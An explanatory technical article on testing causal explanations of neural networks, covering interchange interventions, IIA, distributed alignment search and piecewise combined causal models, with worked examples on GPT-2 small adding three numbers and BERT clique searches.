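# Combining partial causal explanations of a neural network into a piecewise model

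## How a causal explanation of a network is tested, and what partial success means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers can read every number inside the network, but millions of numbers are not an explanation a person can follow. They therefore propose a simple procedure, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", and test whether the network carries it out internally. The theory of causal abstraction provides a criterion for this by treating the network and the procedure as two causal models of the same process. The procedure counts as a correct description if interventions on it have the same effects as matching interventions on the network.

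A causal explanation of a network usually succeeds only in part. It predicts the effects of some interventions and gets others wrong, and its failures often depend on the input. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) proposes joining several partly successful explanations into a piecewise model, which applies different explanations to different inputs.

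### Two causal models of one computation

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of other variables. Input variables depend on no other variables, output variables have no others depending on them, and the rest are intermediate. To run the model, we set the inputs and compute the other variables from them. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate this with a small logic circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If one gate's output is held at 1, the gate's inputs no longer affect it, but everything downstream still computes its value as before.

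A neural network fits this definition because the activation of each unit is a variable, and the connection weights and activation function supply its mechanism. A procedure for adding three numbers also fits. It can have inputs X, Y and Z, one intermediate variable P and an output O, with the mechanisms P = X + Y and O = P + Z. A small causal model like this, which a researcher offers as an explanation of the network, is called a high-level model. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used three-number addition as its motivating example, and the example has stayed in use because the alternative procedures are easy to write down. A network might instead add Y and Z first, or X and Z, or combine all three at once. All of these procedures give the same sum, so checking the network's answers can't show which one it uses.

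Interventions can distinguish them, but the researcher first needs an alignment, which pairs each high-level variable with a part of the network's internal activity. The alignment pairs the high-level inputs and output with the network's own. The hypothesis is that activity at a specified place in the network plays the role of the intermediate variable, X + Y.

### One swap, worked through

The standard experiment is the interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activity in the aligned part. Then the researcher runs the network on a second input, the base, overwrites that part with the recorded activity, and lets the computation finish. The researcher performs the same operation on P in the high-level model. The intervention succeeds if the network and the high-level model produce the same output.

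Let the base be (4, 2, 8) and the source (3, 9, 7), a pair that Pîslar and colleagues use. On the base, P = 4 + 2 = 6 and the output is 14. On the source, P = 3 + 9 = 12. Putting the source's P into the base run gives 12 + 8 = 20, so a network that adds X and Y first, and keeps the result in the aligned part, should now output 20. (The appendix of Pîslar and colleagues prints 11 for the source's P and 19 for the final output, a slip in addition.)

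An output of 14 would mean that the swap changed nothing that mattered. Other outputs would point to other hypotheses. Seven simple ones are available, each with a single intermediate variable:

| What P holds | P on the base | P on the source | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 3 | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| Y | 2 | 9 | 4 + 9 + 8 = 21 |
| Z | 8 | 7 | 4 + 2 + 7 = 13 |
| X + Y | 6 | 12 | 12 + 8 = 20 |
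| Y + Z | 10 | 16 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| X + Z | 12 | 10 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| X + Y + Z | 14 | 19 | 19 |

Two of the rows predict 20, so this swap cannot distinguish "X and Y first" from "Y and Z first", whatever the network outputs. The two hypotheses make the same prediction whenever X and Z change by the same amount between base and source, which happens in 6.7 percent of all pairs when the numbers run from 1 to 10. A single success is weak evidence, so researchers run the experiment over many pairs.

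They then report the share of swaps that succeed, the interchange intervention accuracy or IIA. For a set $\mathcal{D}$ of base and source pairs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{L}_{P\leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{P\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base $b$ after the aligned part has taken its value from source $s$, $\mathcal{H}_{P\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the high-level model's output after the matching swap, and the bracket counts 1 if they are equal and 0 if they are not. There is no credit for a near miss. A network that outputs 21 where the high-level model predicts 20 fails as completely as one that outputs 5. If base and source are always the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary agreement on outputs.

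The swap distinguishes this test from probing, an older technique in which a researcher trains a separate classifier to read some quantity off the network's activity. A probe may find X + Y in activity that the network doesn't use in later steps. Geiger and colleagues argue that probing establishes a correlation, whereas a swap succeeds only if the activity affects the output.

### Finding the part to swap

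Researchers first looked for the aligned part by testing groups of individual neurons. This fails when a variable is spread over many neurons, each of which also carries something else. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network of two hidden units that computes "p and q". Its weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit holds a blend of p and q. If the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true), swapping in p from the source should make the output true. Swapping the first hidden unit leaves the output false, because that unit carries only part of p and some of q. Rotating the pair of hidden values back by 20 degrees makes the first coordinate exactly p, which shows that p lies along a direction involving both units. When that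 coordinate is swapped and the rotation is undone, the network outputs true, as predicted.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such directions by training. The researcher chooses a layer of the network and a number $k$ of dimensions, and starts from an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activity. For each pair of inputs, DAS then

1. rotates the base's activity and the source's activity into the new coordinates;
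2. replaces the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source;
3. rotates back and lets the network finish its computation;
4. compares the network's output with the output that the high-level model gives after its own swap, and adjusts the rotation to shrink the difference.

If the columns of a matrix $Q$ are $k$ perpendicular unit vectors spanning the chosen subspace, steps 1 to 3 replace the base activity $h_b$ with $h_b + QQ^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$. This replaces the base's component in that subspace with the source's and leaves all other directions unchanged. Gradient descent changes only the rotation, not the network or the high-level model.

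DAS can score much higher than a search over individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are of the same kind, with the objects in a pair being either equal or unequal. They tested the hypothesis that the network first judges each pair separately. The best grouping of neurons found by brute-force search reached an IIA of 0.60, while DAS reached 1.00. A low score from a poor search is therefore not evidence against an explanation. DAS is less likely to miss a good alignment, but it still can, because it searches only linear subspaces whose size and location the researcher chose.

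### Exact and approximate abstraction

An IIA of 1.00 is the experimental counterpart of a stricter, mathematical relation. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network and $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level model, and suppose there are three translations from network to explanation: $\delta$ for inputs, $\tau$ for complete internal states and $\omega$ for interventions. The exact condition is that for every input $b$ and every intervention $i$ that has a translation,

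$$\tau\big(\mathcal{L}_i(b)\big) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big).$$

One can get a high-level result from a network intervention by intervening on the network, running it and translating the outcome, or by translating the intervention first and applying it to the high-level model. The condition holds if both methods always give the same result. The explanation then matches the network both in what happens and in what would have happened under each such intervention. The condition alone puts few limits on the translations, so researchers usually require constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own set of network variables. These sets do not overlap and need not include every network variable. For variables that lie along rotated directions, the condition applies to the network as described in the rotated coordinates.

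A single failed intervention is enough to rule out exact abstraction. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, regard this as too strict for science generally. The ideal gas law, for example, is useful although no real gas obeys it exactly. A graded version requires choosing how to score the similarity of two outcomes, how likely each intervention is to be tested, and how to summarise the scores, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) set out in *Causal Abstraction*. IIA scores a match in outputs as 1 and a mismatch as 0, and takes the mean. Beckers and colleagues instead measure the distance between outcomes and take the worst case. An explanation that fails on one swap in a thousand therefore has an IIA of 0.999, but its worst-case distance is the distance between the predicted and actual outcomes on that swap, which can be large.

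IIA is a mean, so its value depends on which inputs and interventions are selected. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on the statistics of such tests, makes this explicit by defining a match or mismatch for each intervention separately. The distribution of inputs and interventions enters only when these results are averaged.

Each interchange intervention gives a match or a mismatch, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) averages these results over a distribution of input pairs. Even a perfect average covers only the pairs tested, so a high IIA supports the proposed correspondence on those pairs without establishing an exact abstraction (*PLOT*, 2026). Interchange interventions also reach only internal states that some real input produces, so agreement under them is a weaker relation than constructive abstraction (*Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, 2026). And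 because IIA compares only outputs, it reflects the high-level model's variables and mechanisms only through their effect on the output (*Programmable Semantic Interventions*, 2026).

### GPT-2 small adds three numbers

Pîslar and colleagues applied these methods to GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. They fine-tuned it on prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=", with each number from 1 to 10, until it solved the task perfectly. There are 1,000 possible inputs, which give a million ordered pairs of base and source. For each of the seven hypotheses in the table above, they used DAS at each layer to look for a subspace that plays the role of P. The activity at one layer consists of 768 numbers for each of six tokens, or 4,608 in all. The subspaces had 64, 128 or 256 dimensions, and the choice of size made little difference.

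Up to layer 4, DAS could locate X, Y and Z separately. Replacing X there can leave Y and Z unchanged, which means that the network has not yet merged them. At layer 11 this is no longer possible, and only the hypothesis that P is the finished sum still works. Between these layers, the scores change gradually. The hypothesis that X and Y are added first does better than those for the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its computation at Y can use X but not Z. The hypothesis that Z is still separate also does comparatively well, which fits with X and Y tending to merge first. Neither of these two hypotheses is accurate throughout these layers.

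The finished-sum hypothesis has a perfect IIA at every layer, including the early ones where the network has not yet added anything. If the swapped subspace carries everything about the source that affects the answer, the network will output the source's answer, whether the subspace holds the sum or the three separate numbers. Success therefore shows that the output depends on the input through that subspace, but not how the network computes it. Pîslar and colleagues call this hypothesis the trivial model. It can hardly fail because its only intermediate variable is the finished output, so it makes no claim about the steps that produce it.

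They conclude from the intermediate scores that a layer represents different quantities for different inputs. This conjecture is reasonable and motivates the piecewise model, but the layer averages do not prove it.

### What an IIA of 70 percent can mean

Suppose an explanation has an IIA of 0.70. The most hopeful reading is that it is exactly right for a definite set of inputs and wrong for the rest. Even then, the set need not contain 70 percent of the inputs, because IIA is measured over pairs of inputs. If a swap's success depends only on the base, the set contains 70 percent. If a swap succeeds only when the base and source are both in the set, the set must contain about 84 percent, because the square root of 0.70 is about 0.84.

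The same score could also come from an explanation that is roughly right everywhere. DAS may have found a subspace that captures most of X + Y but doesn't fully separate neighbouring values, so that about three swaps in ten miss the predicted output, often by one, regardless of the input. Dividing up the inputs would then help little. The explanation may also be misleading because the network computes something else that happens to give the predicted output in most of the pairs.

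Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Bucketing the Good Apples* that shows how close the first and last readings can be. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each of the three is true half the time, and looked for parts of the network that hold the final answer. One candidate at layer 7 had an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs by which swaps succeeded, the well-explained group consisted mainly of inputs where "A and B" is false. On those inputs the answer equals C, so activity that tracks only C is indistinguishable from activity that tracks the answer. If A, B and C are independent, a part of the network that held only C would pass 81 percent of all swaps: every swap in which the source's C is true, and five in eight of the others. The claim that this part holds the answer would then pass every swap among inputs where "A and B" is false,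 but it would be wrong for the network as a whole because the part would hold only C.

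## What a piecewise causal model is and what it predicts

Pîslar and colleagues call their piecewise model a combined causal model. It is a causal model, so it must have a mechanism for every variable and makes predictions about interventions.

### The definition

The construction starts from several high-level models $\mathcal{M}^1,\dots,\mathcal{M}^k$ of the same task. They have identical input variables and identical output variables, but no two of them share an intermediate variable. The researcher also divides the possible inputs into regions $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_k$, one for each model, so that every input belongs to exactly one region. The piecewise model $\mathcal{M}^*$ contains the common inputs and outputs together with the intermediate variables of all $k$ models. If $P$ is an intermediate variable of $\mathcal{M}^j$, its new mechanism is

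$$\mathcal{F}^*_P(\mathbf{v}) = \begin{cases} \mathcal{F}^j_P(\mathbf{v}) & \text{if the input lies in } \Delta_j \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ stands for the current values of the variables. The null value $\varnothing$ means that $P$ is not in use. An input in $\Delta_j$ thus activates the variables of $\mathcal{M}^j$ and sets all other intermediate variables to null.

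This formula covers only the intermediate variables. The output mechanism must also be piecewise. In Pîslar and colleagues' example, it applies the output rule of the model assigned to the input's region.

In all seven hypotheses about addition, the intermediate variable was called P. In a piecewise model, each of these variables needs its own name, such as $P_{XY}$ for X + Y, because each has its own alignment. Pîslar and colleagues reuse the subspaces that DAS found for the original models instead of searching for new alignments.

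### Addition with three regions

Their example divides the inputs by the size of X. If X is at most 3, the model adds X and Y first. If X is 4, 5 or 6, it adds Y and Z first, and if X is above 6, it adds all three numbers at once. These boundaries are an illustration, not a finding about GPT-2. One input from each region gives:

| Input (X, Y, Z) | $P_{XY}$ | $P_{YZ}$ | $P_{XYZ}$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
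| (2, 5, 7) | 7 | ∅ | ∅ | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| (5, 4, 9) | ∅ | 13 | ∅ | 5 + 13 = 18 |
| (8, 3, 6) | ∅ | ∅ | 17 | 17 |

The outputs are the correct sums, as in any of the original models. Interventions inside a region also give the same predictions as an original model. For example, with (2, 5, 7) as the base and (3, 9, 4) as the source, $P_{XY}$ takes the value 12 and the predicted output is 12 + 7 = 19, as in the original model that adds X and Y first.

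The piecewise model does change which variables depend on which. X has no influence on the intermediate variable in the original model that adds Y and Z first, but in the piecewise model, raising X from 3 to 4 turns $P_{YZ}$ from null into a number. In the model that adds X and Y first, X affects the output only through their sum, whereas the piecewise output mechanism also uses X to select which rule to apply. If the network worked this way, it would have to represent the region until it had computed the answer. This can't be tested by alignment because the piecewise model has no variable for the region.

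### When base and source lie in different regions

Let the base be (2, 5, 7) again, but take the source (5, 4, 9) from the middle region. There are three variables to swap:

- $P_{XY}$ is null in the source. The base's output rule is $P_{XY}$ + Z, so it would have to add null to 7, and the definition gives no result for this.
- $P_{YZ}$ changes from null to 13. The base's output rule does not use $P_{YZ}$, so the predicted output remains 14.
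- $P_{XYZ}$ is null in both inputs, so the prediction is again 14.

Swapping all three at once doesn't help. The base still has X = 2, so the output rule still uses $P_{XY}$, which is still null.

The regions contain 300, 300 and 400 of the 1,000 inputs, so the base and source are in different regions in 66 percent of pairs. Each of the million ordered pairs allows three single-variable swaps. Of these three million swaps, 340,000 put a number from the source into the variable that the base uses, 660,000 have no defined prediction, and the other two million should leave the output unchanged.

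Pîslar and colleagues score only swaps between inputs in the same region, like the 340,000. They run the swaps for each original model over all pairs of inputs in advance, then average the results over the pairs inside the region assigned to that model. This shortcut is valid because the original model makes the same prediction as the piecewise model inside that region. But they don't describe a score for pairs from different regions or a rule for computing with null. Leaving these pairs out is compatible with the theory, since the formal condition for abstraction applies only to interventions that have a translation. But it makes the tested claim much narrower than "the network works like this piecewise model".

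One could also fill the gap, and there are several ways to do so. For the swap from (5, 4, 9) into (2, 5, 7), they give different answers:

| Assumption | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| A null from the source leaves the base's own value in place | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| The choice of region moves to the base along with the variables | 2 + 13 = 15 |
| $P_{XY}$ holds X + Y for every input, whatever its region | 9 + 7 = 16 |
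| A single variable holds X + Y in one region and Y + Z in the other | 13 + 7 = 20 |

These are four hypotheses about how the network behaves when part of its activity comes from one region and part from another. GPT-2 will output some number after any swap, so an experiment could tell them apart. An output of 16 would be the hardest to reconcile with the piecewise model, because it would suggest that the network computes X + Y on both sides of the boundary.

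Li and colleagues ran swaps across regions, but only for one hypothesis with one alignment. In their logic task, the part of layer 7 that seemed to hold the answer to "(A and B) or C" gives two regions, one where "A and B" is false and one where it is true. Swaps inside either region mostly succeed, and swaps between the regions often fail. A part that held only C would produce this pattern, because the answer equals C in the first region and is true in the second whatever the swap does. Between the regions, about half of the swaps would fail if A, B and C were independent. A researcher who tested such a part only inside the regions would find a perfect IIA in both and would not notice that the part doesn't hold the answer.

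Their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a larger language model, is more troubling for tests confined to regions. The prompts ask which language people speak in a given city, and the researchers looked for a subspace that carries the language. A swap should make the model name the language of the source city. IIA on held-out data was only 14.3 percent, yet it was about 98 percent within each of two groups, the English-speaking and the Spanish-speaking cities. When both cities are English-speaking, the predicted answer is English with or without the swap, so even a subspace that carried nothing would pass. Only swaps between cities with different languages can show that the subspace carries the language, and those swaps mostly failed.

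### Whether a null variable is inactive in the network

Pîslar and colleagues describe the network as being in different computational states for different inputs, with each region activating its own variables. On this reading, a null value means that the variable is inactive in the network, which is a stronger claim than saying nothing about the variable outside its region. Swaps can test this claim. If $P_{YZ}$ is inactive when X is at most 3, then swapping its subspace between two such inputs should not change the output. The two million "no change" predictions are all of this kind, and the faithfulness score includes none of them.

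In the example, $P_{XYZ}$ clearly fails the test. The trivial model has a perfect IIA at every layer of GPT-2 small, so swapping the subspace aligned with $P_{XYZ}$ always makes the network output the source's sum. The piecewise model sets $P_{XYZ}$ to null whenever X is 6 or less. For the base (2, 5, 7) and the source (3, 9, 4), it therefore predicts that the swap will leave the output at 14, but the network will output 16. Two inputs drawn at random have the same sum only 5.5 percent of the time, so this prediction is nearly always wrong. A simple repair is to give the trivial region no intermediate variable and let its output depend directly on the inputs. This removes no information about the steps, because the trivial model doesn't describe them anyway.

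The partial sums are harder to repair, because a good alignment for the original model makes the null value harder to encode. For example, Y + Z is 13 for both (2, 4, 9) and (5, 4, 9). A subspace that held only Y + Z would have the same activity on both inputs, but the piecewise model requires $P_{YZ}$ to be null on one and 13 on the other. An alignment includes a function that maps the subspace's activity to a high-level value, and a function can't map the same activity to two values. The subspace could encode the null value only if it also carried information about X. DAS wasn't trained to find such a subspace, since its training target was the original model, in which $P = Y + Z$ for every input.

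The subspaces may also overlap. Constructive abstraction gives each high-level variable its own part of the network, but DAS searched for each subspace separately, and nothing in its training prevented overlap. Some overlap with the subspace for the complete sum is likely. That subspace carries everything about the input that affects the answer, so a subspace entirely outside it would probably have little effect on the output. A subspace that carries a partial sum does affect the output, so it presumably shares some directions with the subspace for the complete sum. Removing the variable for the complete sum would avoid this overlap, but $P_{XY}$ and $P_{YZ}$ both depend on Y and could still overlap with each other.

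The swaps that Pîslar and colleagues ran in advance provide much of the evidence needed to check the null values. They cover all pairs of inputs for every original model, including pairs later assigned to another model's region. Suppose two inputs belong to the region for X + Y, but swapping the subspace for Y + Z between them changes the output exactly as the Y + Z model predicts. Then the variable that the piecewise model sets to null is active on those inputs. This can easily happen because an input that fits several explanations is assigned to only one.

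The language experiment suggests a method for finding new alignments. Its training procedure, which Li and colleagues took from earlier work, trains a subspace to change the answer when the prompt asks about the language and to leave the answer alone when the prompt asks about something else, such as the continent. The corresponding procedure for a piecewise model would train each subspace to have its predicted effect inside its region and no effect elsewhere. This training might also remove much of the information the subspace is meant to hold. Li and colleagues conclude that their subspace became partly isolated from the other attributes only by losing most of the information about language.

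### One model or several

A piecewise model meets the formal definition of a single causal model because every variable has a mechanism and every input leads to exactly one set of values. The mechanisms contain a switch, but so do many ordinary procedures. For example, a single program can compute absolute values by returning positive numbers unchanged and reversing the sign of negative ones.

The definition doesn't limit the number or shape of the regions. In the extreme case, each of the 1,000 inputs has its own region and its own intermediate variable. The model is then a lookup table, which could record, for example, that $P$ is 7 and the output is 14 for (2, 5, 7). It would have full coverage, since no input goes to the trivial model. The only swap inside a region would replace an input's activity with its own, which changes nothing and so always succeeds. (The averaging formula of Pîslar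 and colleagues divides by the number of pairs of different inputs in the region, so for a region of one input it gives zero divided by zero.) The table would match the network on every swap that counts but explain nothing about addition.

The table is the extreme case of a gradual effect. With $r$ regions of equal size, the share of pairs that lie inside a single region is $1/r$, so two regions leave half of the pairs in the test and a thousand leave a thousandth. Each additional region therefore makes the model more flexible and the test easier. Pîslar and colleagues stay far from the extreme by choosing from a short list of candidate models written down beforehand, but the definition does not require this.

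The description of the regions matters as much as their number. A reader can apply a short rule such as "X is at most 3" to an input nobody has tested. A list of 300 inputs with no evident pattern is itself a small lookup table, even if the model attached to it is simple.

Scores inside regions can't show whether the network itself contains one mechanism with a switch. Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an input's region from the network's internal activity, and in the language task these were right 90 percent of the time. So the activity contains information about the region, but later layers may not use it. A better test would be to find the activity that represents the region and replace only that with the corresponding activity from an input in another region. If the network then applied the other region's rule to the original input, the switch would be part of the mechanism.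 *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* defines a stricter relation, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each high-level mechanism has to correspond to a definite arrangement of components in the network. A mechanism that contains a switch would therefore need components that do the switching. Without evidence of this kind, it is safer to regard a piecewise model as several explanations, each with a stated range.

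### Mixtures and glued models

A piecewise model differs from a mixture of causal models, in which a hidden variable selects the mechanisms that produce each observation. D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, give one definition that covers several versions of this idea. In a mixture, two patients with the same recorded symptoms might belong to different components, and a doctor could only estimate how probable each component is. In a piecewise model, the region depends only on the input, which is fully visible. A hidden variable would add nothing to an ordinary run of GPT-2 small, because the input determines everything that happens inside the network. The word "mixture" is used loosely, though, and Pîslar's GitHub page lists a repository whose title begins "Learning Mixtures of Causal Models".

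Gluing joins models that describe different parts of one system. Suppose one model contains only P = X + Y and another contains only O = P + Z. Joining them at their shared variable, P, gives the complete two-step procedure. Englberger and Dhami (2026), in *One Model to Rule Them All*, work out when such a merger exists and has a canonical form, both for models with a common subsystem and for models with a common abstraction. Both parts of the two-step procedure operate on every input, whereas a piecewise model joins rival accounts of the same computation, only one of which operates on a given input.

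Models that share variables can also contradict each other. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* starts from several causal models over different but overlapping sets of variables and looks for larger models consistent with all of them. Requiring this consistency rules out some of the larger models and some of the smaller ones. The regions of a piecewise model never overlap and its intermediate variables are all distinct, so no piece can count as evidence against another. Swaps across regions could supply the missing constraint if the model made definite predictions about those swaps.

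D'Acunto and Battiloro (2025), in *The Relativity of Causal Knowledge*, keep the models separate instead of merging them. They consider a network of subjects, such as AI agents or sensors, each with its own causal model. Two subjects can exchange causal knowledge if their models have a common abstraction. In their example, A and B share one abstraction and B and C share another, so A's knowledge reaches C only through B and loses detail on the way. They represent the network with a sheaf, a structure that records which local pieces of information fit together. A global section of the sheaf assigns each subject a probability distribution, so that neighbours' distributions agree once translated into their common abstraction. D'Acunto and Battiloro regard the search for a single true causal model as misconceived. GPT-2 small is a different case, because its computation is fully known and every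 explanation can be checked against it. The models of addition have a common abstraction, the sum of the three numbers, but each model computes that sum correctly, so they agree on it whichever steps the network takes.

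## How inputs are assigned to explanations

The definition of a piecewise model takes the regions as given, so researchers have to find them separately. To do this, they perform swaps between many pairs of inputs and record the results in a graph, where each node is an input and each edge marks a successful swap. They then look for sets of inputs with many edges among them. The methods differ mainly in how many failed swaps are allowed within a set.

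### Sets with no failed swaps

The strictest rule accepts a set of inputs only if every swap between two of them succeeds in both directions. An edge then joins every pair, so the set is a clique. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) looked for cliques in BERT, a 2018 language model they fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single noun. For example, "the children are holding flowers" implies "the children are holding plants", because flowers are plants. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the direction of the implication. The high-level model has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two nouns, and reverses that relation if the sentences contain "not".

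The data set has 2,678 examples, and BERT might store the noun relation in any of 36 places (12 layers at each of three tokens). Testing every pair of examples in every place would have taken more than 250 million swaps. The researchers therefore ran a random selection of swaps in each place, chose the place whose results clustered most, and ran all seven million swaps there.

Finding the largest clique in a graph is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large graphs. The method therefore prunes the graph step by step. It first removes the examples with the fewest edges that mark a change in the output, until each remaining example has a minimum number of such edges. Then it removes the examples with the fewest edges of any kind until only a clique remains.

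The condition that some swaps in a clique must change the output as predicted rules out cliques for vectors that have no effect. Suppose BERT answers every example correctly and the swapped vector does not affect the output. The high-level model predicts no change whenever two examples have the same noun relation, so all of those swaps succeed. Each relation occurs in half of the data, so the examples with one relation would form a clique of 1,339.

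The search found four separate cliques, of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, which together make up 9 percent of the data. They are unlikely to be due to chance, because if each edge were present independently with probability one half, the expected number of cliques with more than 20 examples would be below $10^{-8}$. The examples in the largest clique are also recognisably similar, since they use only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the data set. The sizes are lower bounds, because a greedy search can miss a larger clique and only one of the 36 places was tested completely. Geiger and colleagues also mention that BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, which is close to the idea behind the piecewise model.

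In 2021 Geiger and colleagues applied the same rule to a harder inference task, with sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". They sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran all million ordered pairs for each candidate place in the network. They tested 13 hypotheses. Under each, the network works out the relation between one pair of matching words or phrases before it answers. For each hypothesis, they looked for the largest clique with at least one edge that marked a change in the output. In BERT, the largest clique they found for the hypothesis about the object phrases ("bread" in "no bread") had 383 examples, and those for the other twelve had between 55 and 214. In an LSTM, an older kind of network that did much worse on the task, they found no clique with more than 25 examples for any hypothesis.

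They preferred cliques to a simple count of edges because the explanation is an exact abstraction of the network on a clique, at least for the swaps tested. They also used clique size to compare the explanation with rivals formed by adding a word to the object phrases or leaving one or two out. Every rival had a smaller clique. The closest, which added the subject noun of the first sentence, had a clique of 372 examples, and the difference of 11 examples in 1,000 is weak grounds for choosing between the two.

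A few failed swaps can make the largest clique much smaller. Suppose 1,000 inputs are divided into 500 couples, and every swap succeeds except those between the two members of a couple. Then 500 of the 499,500 pairs fail, and the IIA is 0.999. But a clique can contain only one member of each couple, so the largest has 500 inputs, half of the total. The largest clique would be no larger if each couple failed in only one direction. Pîslar and colleagues call the clique rule too rigid for this reason.

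### A threshold on the average

Their alternative is to require a minimum average. For each explanation they build an evaluation graph, with every possible input as a node. Two inputs allow two swaps, because either can be the base. The edge between them has weight 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. The IIA of a set $S$ of $n$ inputs is the average weight over its pairs:

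$$\mathrm{IIA}(S)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S} w(i,j)$$

An explanation can be assigned the region $S$ if this average is at least $\lambda$, a threshold the researcher chooses. When $\lambda = 1$, $S$ must again be a clique. Pîslar and colleagues used thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8.

Unlike the earlier graphs, which had an edge only when both swaps succeeded, the evaluation graph gives a pair a weight of 0.5 when only one does. Swaps that work in only one direction are easy to produce. In the earlier example, "(A and B) or C", the aligned part might hold only C although the explanation says it holds the answer. If all three are true in one input and false in another, moving the part from the true input to the false one makes C true, so the answer becomes true, as predicted. In the other direction, the explanation predicts that the answer becomes false, but it stays true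 because A and B are still true. The pair therefore gets half credit even though the explanation is wrong.

*Input swap graphs*, a post on work done at the AI company Conjecture, describes similar cases for a related method that needs no explanation in advance. Its graph joins two inputs if swapping a component's activity between them leaves the output unchanged, and an algorithm groups the inputs into densely connected communities. Ideally, each community corresponds to one value of a variable, whereas a region in an evaluation graph should contain many values. The post shows that inputs can all be joined to one another without sharing a value. If a program computes a + b but returns only whether the sum is odd or even, inputs with sums of 3 and 5 are joined even though the component that holds the sum distinguishes them. Evaluation graphs have the same problem, since a wrong explanation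 will often predict the right output by accident when the only outputs are true and false. Such accidents are rarer when the task is to add three numbers from 1 to 10, because there are 28 possible outputs.

Once the evaluation graphs exist, a greedy algorithm divides the inputs:

1. For each explanation, sort the unassigned inputs by degree, from the best connected to the worst.
2. Go down the list and add inputs to a set while its IIA stays at or above $\lambda$.
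3. Compare the sets. The explanation with the largest one receives it as a region, and those inputs leave the other graphs.
4. Repeat until every input has a region or no explanation fits any of the rest. The trivial model takes what is left.

### An example with eight inputs

Pîslar and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with two explanations, $i$ and $j$, eight inputs and $\lambda = 0.4$. The eight inputs form 28 pairs, and the weights in $j$'s graph add up to 8, so $j$'s IIA over all inputs is 8/28, or about 0.29, which is below the required 0.4. Sorted by degree, the inputs are 1, 7, 4, 5, 3, 2, 8, 6.

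The procedure adds inputs 1, 7, 4 and 5 to the set, skips 3, adds 2, and skips 8 and 6. The five inputs in the set form 10 pairs with a total weight of 4.5, which gives an IIA of 0.45. Only inputs 3, 8 and 6 remain for explanation $i$, and its graph has no edges among them, so they are assigned to the trivial model. The piecewise model therefore explains 5 of the 8 inputs, or 62.5 percent.

All five belong to $j$. Since $i$ contributes nothing, the example's "combination" of $i$ and $j$ is just $j$ with a restricted range.

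The example also departs from the algorithm as the main text describes it, and the pseudocode differs from both in places:

| | Main text | Pseudocode | Eight-input example |
|---|---|---|---|
| When an input would break the threshold | Stop | Continue with the next input | Continue with the next input |
| Which explanation gets the first region | The one with the largest set | The one with the largest set | The one with the highest IIA over all inputs |
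| Whether an explanation can have a second turn | Unclear | Yes | No second turn occurs |

The main text also says to add inputs until the next one would give an IIA that "exceeds" $\lambda$, but this is just a slip for "falls below".

Whether the search stops at the first failure or continues can greatly affect how many inputs it finds. Suppose an explanation works inside each of two groups of 300 inputs but never between them, and $\lambda = 1$. Every input has 299 edges, so the sorted order is arbitrary. If the first two inputs come from different groups, a search that stops at the first failure ends with one input, while a search that continues ends with a whole group of 300.

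The order in which explanations are assigned inputs matters when one is mediocre on all inputs and another is excellent on some. Suppose explanation A has an IIA of 0.6, spread evenly over 1,000 inputs, while explanation B succeeds on every swap among 500 of those inputs and fails on all other swaps, for an IIA of about 0.25. With $\lambda = 0.95$, A can be assigned only a small set of inputs. But if the explanation with the highest IIA goes first, that set may include inputs that B explains perfectly.

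The definition of a piecewise model gives each explanation one region. If an explanation is selected twice, the researcher has to merge its two sets of inputs or treat them as separate regions. Merging can lower the IIA below the threshold. For example, two sets of 100 inputs may each have an IIA of 1, but if all swaps between them fail, the merged set has an IIA of only 0.50. Keeping the sets separate preserves their scores but leaves the explanation untested on swaps between them.

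A set with one input needs its own rule because its IIA is undefined. The algorithm has to accept such a set at the start, or it could never add a second input. But if a single input also counts as a finished region and explanations can take more than one turn, every leftover input can become a region, and none are assigned to the trivial model. The example avoids this by leaving inputs 3, 6 and 8 unexplained, although each would pass on its own.

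### Near-cliques

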